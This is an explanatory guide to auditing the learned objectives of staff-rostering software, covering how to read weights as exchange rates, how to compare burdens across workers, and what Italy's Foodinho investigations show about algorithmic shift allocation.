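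## How to audit a learned objective

Researchers often judge a learned objective by how closely its rosters match the old ones. This rewards software for copying an unfair scheduler. Suppose a head nurse gave one nurse 20 of a month's 30 night shifts and two others five each. Software that copies this roster exactly scores 100%. A roster that gives each nurse ten nights can match at most 20 of the 30 assignments, so it scores no more than 67%, and a hospital with a pass mark of 80% would reject it.

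In *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling*, Jha, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict in synthetic schedules modelled on an outpatient pain clinic. Their program puts contracted hours first and an even mix of shift types second. Over six months it filled every required shift, while the schedules it was meant to improve on left gaps in several months. The total difference between assigned and contracted work fell from 0.45–1.25 full-time posts a month to 0.15–0.32. But only 68.8% to 77.4% of the assignments matched the earlier schedules, and the match was worse in months when the fairness and coverage rules left the program less flexibility.

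Accuracy is still useful for finding mistakes. A mismatch may reveal a rule that nobody entered, such as Ben not being allowed to lock up alone, so an auditor should look for the reason behind mismatches without treating each one as a fault. To decide whether the objective is acceptable, the auditor needs other checks:

| Step | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the past rosters | Who made and changed each one, the law and staffing at the time, and whether software proposed it | The weights depend heavily on rosters that nobody would want to copy |
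| 2. Read the weights as exchange rates | The full formula, with its units | A rate that nobody will defend |
| 3. Find every set of weights that fits | Past decisions and the alternatives to each | Rosters change across the range, and nobody can justify the value in use |
| 4. Rerun the same weeks under other weights | Requests, availability, staffing needs and cover costs | A small cost would have spared workers a large burden |
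| 5. Compare burdens | Nights, weekends, short rests, refused requests and hours for each worker | A gap that chance, contracts and availability don't explain |
| 6. Ask workers to judge unlabelled rosters | Rosters for the same weeks from different objectives | Workers consistently prefer another objective, or some find their shifts unworkable |
| 7. Repeat after retraining | The earlier results and a fixed set of test weeks | Weights or burdens shift without any new human decisions |

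### Tracing the past rosters

Suppose Ana's shop has 156 weekly rosters. Managers made 52 of them before a fair-workweek law took effect and 26 while two posts were vacant. Software proposed another 30, which the manager approved without changes. The remaining 48, less than a third, show what a manager chose under the present law with a full team.

The auditor doesn't have to discard the other 108 rosters. Those from before the law can still help if the analyst uses the costs that applied then. The auditor can test the objective by estimating the weights again without each group of rosters in turn, and then without each manager's rosters. If the value of a granted request rises from $75 to $110 when one manager's rosters are left out, the objective averages the preferences of managers who disagreed, and the company has to decide whether it wants that average.

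Finished rosters rarely show which rules somebody had to bend to make them, but software can record this as it works. Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi (2026), in *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation*, describe a system that a water utility in Suita, Japan, began using in May 2026. If no roster satisfies all the rules, the system tries to produce one with fewer weekly days off than the rules require. A checking sheet then lists each shortage and any meeting the system moved. With a few years of these sheets, an auditor could separate normal weeks from emergencies without relying on anyone's memory.

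### Reading the weights as exchange rates

A weight of 3 means little by itself. If the objective also includes wages, dividing by the weight on a dollar of wages gives a price:

price of one violation = *w*ᵢ / *w*_dollar

Suppose a learned objective adds 0.04 penalty points for each dollar of wages, 3 for a refused request and 1.8 for a short rest between shifts. A refused request then counts as much as $75 in wages, and a short rest as much as $45. The system will therefore spend up to $75 on cover to grant a day off, and it will give one worker a short rest if that lets it grant a colleague's request. Managers and workers can debate these trade-offs without knowing any mathematics. If nobody will defend one of them, the weights behind it need to change, even if they fit the old rosters well.

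The auditor needs to read the whole formula, because the scale of each item can change what its weight means. *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, describes such a case at Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. Foodinho gave riders a score that determined who could book shifts first. In Florence, orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work during the busiest weekend dinner hours 17%, and missed shifts 5%.

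Missed shifts could affect a rider's score more than their 5% weight suggests, because the system rescaled each part of the score so that the lowest result in the city became 0 and the highest became 5. If riders' results for missed shifts ranged from 4 to 5, a difference of one point became a difference of five, which moved the weighted total by 0.25 points instead of 0.05. The system then rescaled the total in the same way. A rider's score could also fall because other riders had improved.

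Descriptions of an objective can be misleading too. Jha and colleagues describe their four goals as ranked, so that a lower goal never outweighs a higher one. But their formula adds up weighted deviations from all four, which produces a strict ranking only if the weights are far enough apart. An auditor would have to check the weights in the program.

Some exchange rates depend on whether a roster has too few shifts or too many. Mihaylov and colleagues studied 36 handmade rosters from a Belgian ward, where most violations of one rule fell slightly below its minimum and a few went far above its maximum. A single weight for that rule would hide the difference, so the auditor should estimate separate exchange rates for one shift too few and one shift too many.

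An objective can also omit an item altogether. The weighted part of the Suita objective penalizes uneven duty at a branch office, branch duty repeated after a short gap, and days with only one manager, but it doesn't penalize refusing a requested day off. This omission is harmless if a hard constraint guarantees the request. Otherwise, the software can refuse it without penalty.

### Finding every set of weights that fits

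Many sets of weights can reproduce the same rosters, so an auditor needs to know how far each weight could move before the fit became noticeably worse. If *L*\* is the lowest total loss that any weights achieve and *t* is the extra loss the auditor will tolerate, the range for weight *j* comes from solving two problems:

minimize *w*ⱼ, then maximize *w*ⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *L*ᵢ(*w*) ≤ *L*\* + *t*

The range of values an auditor reports depends on the tolerance. Ana's manager was inconsistent, refusing a request at $70 but granting one at $80. Any value between $70 and $80 gives the lowest total loss, which is $10. Allowing a loss of $15 widens the range to between $65 and $85. Nobody can derive the right tolerance from the data, so the auditor should report the range for more than one tolerance.

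An objective with 50 weights requires 100 of these calculations. Each gives a complete set of weights, which the auditor should keep together, because the highest value of one weight may fit the data only if another is low. The auditor then makes a roster with each set. If Ana gets her Saturday off in every roster, the uncertainty doesn't matter to her that week. If she gets it in only half, her day off depends on which set of weights is used, and the past rosters don't settle that.

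Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a similar approach to audit the objectives of language models. They calculate how probable each possible set of weights is, rather than a single best estimate, and update these probabilities as they add evidence in rounds. The spread of probable weights should shrink with each round. If it grows, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or the model may be missing a factor that explains the behaviour. A rostering auditor could add one quarter's decisions at a time and look for the quarter in which the spread stops shrinking, which might be when a new manager arrived.

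### Rerunning the same weeks

A range of weights is too abstract for someone who wants to know about next Saturday, so the auditor turns it into rosters by rerunning past weeks. Each rerun keeps the requests, availability and staffing needs the same and changes only the weights.

Suppose Ana's shop received four requests for a day off in one month, and covering them would have cost $40, $70, $80 and $140. The manager's earlier decisions fit any value between $60 and $90 for a granted request. The table also includes $150, the amount Ana's Saturday was worth to her, on the assumption that all four workers valued their day off equally.

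| Value of a granted request | Requests granted | Total cost of cover |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1 | $40 |
| $75 | 2 | $110 |
| $90 | 3 | $190 |
| $150 | 4 | $330 |

The software grants one request with a value of $60 and three with a value of $90, so the two additional days off cost $70 + $80 = $150. Both values fit the manager's record equally well. The company can now ask the manager and the staff whether two more people should get a day off that month for $150. This question would not have come up if the company had installed the software with a value of $60.

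The rerun also shows that the software grants the $40 request and refuses the $140 one at every weight in the manager's range. If the $140 request comes from the only person who can lock up, that person will be refused every month at any of these weights, because the software always grants the cheapest requests first. Raising the weight slightly won't help. The shop would have to train somebody else to lock up or limit how often the same person can be refused.

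An auditor who reruns the software with different weights assumes that people would have behaved the same way under them. If the shop had granted three requests a month instead of one, more people might have asked, and the real cost would have exceeded $150. The result is most reliable for small changes over short periods. The auditor should also give the software the same computing time in every run, because otherwise a roster may be worse only because the search stopped early.

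### Comparing burdens across workers and groups

An objective with reasonable weights can still put most of the burden on a few people. To check for this, the auditor counts each worker's nights, weekends, short rests, refused requests and hours, both in the rosters people worked and in the reruns. According to Gallino and Apaolaza, nearly every retailer already has the raw data for such an analysis, but most use it only to run payroll or prove they comply with the law.

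Raw counts aren't comparable if people work different hours. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) measures availability as the number of days a doctor isn't absent, multiplied by the doctor's employment rate. (The employment rate drops out if part-time work already appears in the data as extra days of absence, since that would count it twice.) Each person's fair share of *N* night shifts is then

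*e*ᵢ = *N* · *a*ᵢ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the availability of worker *i*. Suppose a ward has 24 nights to fill. One full-time nurse is present for 20 days, a half-time nurse for 20 and another full-time nurse for only ten because of leave. Their availabilities are 20, 10 and 10, so their fair shares are 12, 6 and 6 nights. If each of them worked eight, the roster would look equal, but the half-time nurse would have worked a third more than her share.

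The Gini coefficient is a common way to summarize inequality in one number:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the burden on worker *i*, *n* is the number of workers and *x̄* is the average burden. *G* is zero if everyone has the same burden. It is 0.33 for the three nurses with 20, 5 and 5 nights, and would be 0.67 if one of them worked all 30. The auditor can allow for part-time work and absences by dividing each person's burden by their fair share before calculating *G*.

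Any single measure can miss something. Jha and colleagues calculate how much the mix of shift types varies between doctors. A doctor with ten clinic shifts and ten procedure shifts has the same mix as one with two of each, so this index would show no inequality between them. That is why they also need their separate measure of contracted hours. The Gini coefficient would be the same whether the extra nights went to a random nurse each month or always to temporary staff.

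For this reason the auditor also compares groups, such as part-time and full-time staff, new and long-serving staff, or women and men. These comparisons are difficult in small teams. Suppose a ward has four temporary and four permanent nurses, and the four with the most refused requests are all temporary. There are 70 ways to choose four nurses out of eight, so this would happen by chance once in 70 times. In a ward with three of each, the equivalent pattern would happen by chance once in 20 times, and because no stronger pattern is possible, even the worst result there is only moderate evidence.

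Pooling data from several wards or shops helps, provided the auditor compares people within each workplace before combining the results. Many real gaps are too small to detect without pooling. In the US survey described earlier, 24.9% of white workers and 28.7% of non-white workers had difficulty getting time off. An auditor would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level. Data from one shop with 20 employees can't rule out such a gap. But an auditor who compares five burdens across four pairs of groups makes 20 comparisons, and should expect about one to look significant by chance.

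The count should run across month boundaries. When Kobayashi and colleagues had their program solve each month without information about the previous one, they found 16 cases in which a worker had too many days off in a week that spanned two months. An audit that checks each month separately could miss a late shift on the 31st followed by an early one on the 1st.

### Asking workers to judge unlabelled rosters

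Counts can't show whether a person would rather work two Sundays or one night, so the auditor next asks the workers. The auditor uses different objectives to make two or more rosters for the same weeks, then shows them unlabelled and in random order. Each worker first compares their own shifts across the rosters, then judges whether each roster is fair to everyone.

In the earlier tests in Belgium and at the University of Yamanashi Hospital, only head nurses judged the rosters. Schedulers should take part, since they notice skill gaps that others miss, but the auditor should report their answers separately. If managers prefer one roster and workers another, averaging the scores would hide the conflict that the audit is meant to find.

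Workers may recognize a roster they worked, especially if it disrupted a holiday. The auditor can avoid this by using requests for the coming month, before anyone has seen a roster. If 20 workers have no real preference between two rosters, at least 15 will still choose the same one about 4% of the time, so a split of 12 to 8 is very weak evidence of a preference.

A majority can also outvote someone whose roster is terrible. An auditor can catch this by asking each person whether they could work the proposed shifts at all, and investigating every "no" even if the other 19 are satisfied.

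### Repeating the audit

Retraining can change the objective unintentionally. To detect this, the company can keep a fixed set of test weeks, including the month with the four requests, and rerun the software on them after every update. If the software used to grant two of the four requests and now grants one, but managers have made no new decisions, it has probably been learning from its own rosters.

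Fairness can also change while the software stays the same. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes a system that kept its estimates of market values fixed while cheap and expensive segments appreciated at different rates, so its errors shifted from one segment to the other. Something similar can happen in Ana's shop. If the temp agency raises the price of every shift by $15, the four requests cost $55, $85, $95 and $155 to cover. With a value of $90, the rostering software now grants two of them instead of three.

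*Fairness Drift* criticizes laws that require an audit only on a fixed date or after the system is modified. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software, while the EU requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. For a rostering system, sensible reasons for a new audit include retraining, a new law, a change in the cost of cover and several staff leaving.

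### Auditing models with no readable weights

Some systems, such as ORTEC's prototype, have no list of weights to inspect. The auditor can still vary the inputs and see how the roster changes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing as experiments that control the factors that may influence a decision.

The auditor begins by running the same week several times with the same inputs, because some search programs give a different answer each time. Any differences between these runs are noise. The next test might swap Ana's and Ben's past shifts while keeping their skills, contracts and availability the same. If the Saturday shift also switches between them, the software is assigning it based on who worked it before.

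An auditor can find the highest cover cost at which the software will grant a request, even if the software doesn't store that figure. Suppose the software grants Ana's request when cover is free and refuses it when cover costs $200. The auditor tries $100, then $50 if the request is refused or $150 if it is granted, and keeps halving the range. Eight runs locate the switching point to within a dollar. This works only if the software takes cost into account. The result applies only to that request in that week, so the auditor has to repeat the test for other people and busier weeks.

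Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and a bias may appear in only one of them, such as part-time women during short-staffed weeks. Some combinations also never occur in practice, so a strange result for one of those may not matter.

An auditor can also treat the software as if it were the scheduler and infer an objective from its decisions. This is easier than studying a manager, because the auditor can choose the circumstances and get as many decisions as needed. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models, reconstructing a model's learned objective in a separate form that people can take apart, inspect and repair.

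Bou and colleagues test whether such a reconstruction is reliable by inserting irrelevant words into the text and checking whether the inferred objective's uncertainty rises, as it should. If the uncertainty falls, the objective probably relies on a shortcut. They can also train the original model on the inferred objective and compare it with a model trained on the true one. In their main experiment, on toxic language, the two models improved at similar rates. An auditor of a rostering system could add staff ID numbers as an irrelevant feature, then check whether the inferred weights predict the software's rosters for new weeks.

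Bou and colleagues knew the true objective because they had chosen it, but an outside auditor of a commercial product usually doesn't know it. Even a good reconstruction shows only what the software is optimizing. The auditor would still have to use the inferred weights to work out how much of one goal the software gives up for another, and compare the burdens on staff.

Some systems combine a prediction with a readable objective, and an auditor can test the two parts separately. Jha and colleagues use a small language model to read the notes attached to shifts, and log the text, the reason and the result for each note. An auditor can easily use this log to question the model's assumptions. For example, the model counts a note that a doctor stayed late as a sign that the doctor was available, although the doctor may have had no choice.

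### Published audits

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of a rostering product, covering its data, its weights and the burdens it creates. Suppliers publish little that would help an auditor. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products. Of these, 32 advertised features for complying with labour law, and 23 mentioned specific provisions of fair-workweek laws, but none disclosed how the features worked.

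Hiring software has had more attention, but *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a case study of candidate screening, found few companies that had openly gone through an independent audit. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an end-to-end fairness audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that cooperated with the researchers.

The investigations of Foodinho come closest to a public audit of shift allocation. A report by the European Trade Union Institute describes how technical experts examined the rider app from outside. According to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, they posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android and analysed the data it sent. They found that the app tracked riders outside working hours and shared their data with undisclosed companies. They also found a score that didn't match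 the one Foodinho had documented.

Inspectors from Garante Privacy, who could look inside the system, found a second "rating" in July 2023. It had been fixed at 4.5 for every rider in Italy since 2021 and was not used there. If this was the number the outside experts had seen, the discrepancy was real but did not affect anyone's shifts. Foodinho learned of the rating only during the inspection.

The inspectors also compared the company's description with the results. Foodinho said riders could freely book the shifts they wanted, but its own figures showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan were full every day, so riders with lower scores could not get them. In a separate case in 2023, a Palermo court found three parts of the score discriminatory: orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed shifts. Together they made up 67% of the score in Florence.

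These legal investigations left much of the audit described here undone. An auditor with the same access could have rerun a month of bookings with different weights and counted how many riders would have gained a Friday or Saturday shift.

### Who should audit, and how employers can game the result

An employer's own staff have the easiest access to the data but may not want to find a problem. The supplier knows the program best but has to sell it. Foodinho's case shows what can go wrong when a company controls the evidence. To prove that people were involved in its decisions, Foodinho submitted an expert report that found 198 manual changes in seven days. Garante Privacy considered this far too few for a system with thousands of riders, and noted that the changes adjusted scores or shifts after the system had assigned the scores.

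The same report examined deactivated accounts, but its search selected only records that contained a staff member's email address. It therefore excluded any account the system had closed by itself, which was the issue in dispute. An auditor should draw the sample from the full records and choose the test weeks without telling the employer in advance.

Workers can supply a second set of records. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), drivers, organisers and researchers spent two years auditing Uber's pay and pricing with data that drivers had obtained through access requests. They found evidence of several harmful trends. Such an audit doesn't depend on the company's choice of data, but volunteers may not be typical, and one worker's records don't show what colleagues got. EDRi also acknowledges that outside technical work is expensive.

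An employer can improve an audit result without improving the rosters. Managers can lower the refusal rate by discouraging requests. If the audit counts only work after 10 p.m. as night work, the software may assign more shifts that end at 9:45. An employer could also run a fairer version of the software during the audit.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes making audits withstand advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem, and studies how auditors can use what they already know to detect it. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines the limits of company manipulation. In rostering, the auditor can compare the rosters the employer supplies with payroll, clock-in times and the schedules workers saved on their phones. A fairer roster produced only for the audit would not match those records.

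Regulators can demand records that nobody else can get, but they need to follow up on their orders. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* explains that the authority fined the company €2.6 million in 2021. The authority also ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms were fair and accurate, and to reassess the customer-feedback score each time the algorithm changed. In 2024 the authority found that riders still lacked adequate safeguards against automated decisions, including a way to contest them. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the new measures again included preventing discriminatory use of customer feedback.

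In an ordinary hospital or shop, the employer can pay for the audit, and managers and workers' representatives can choose the auditor together. The auditor needs access to the full records and the software, and the right to report the results to both sides. Everyone on the roster can then see the learned weights, the results of the reruns and the burden figures, with small groups combined so that nobody can identify a colleague's refused requests.
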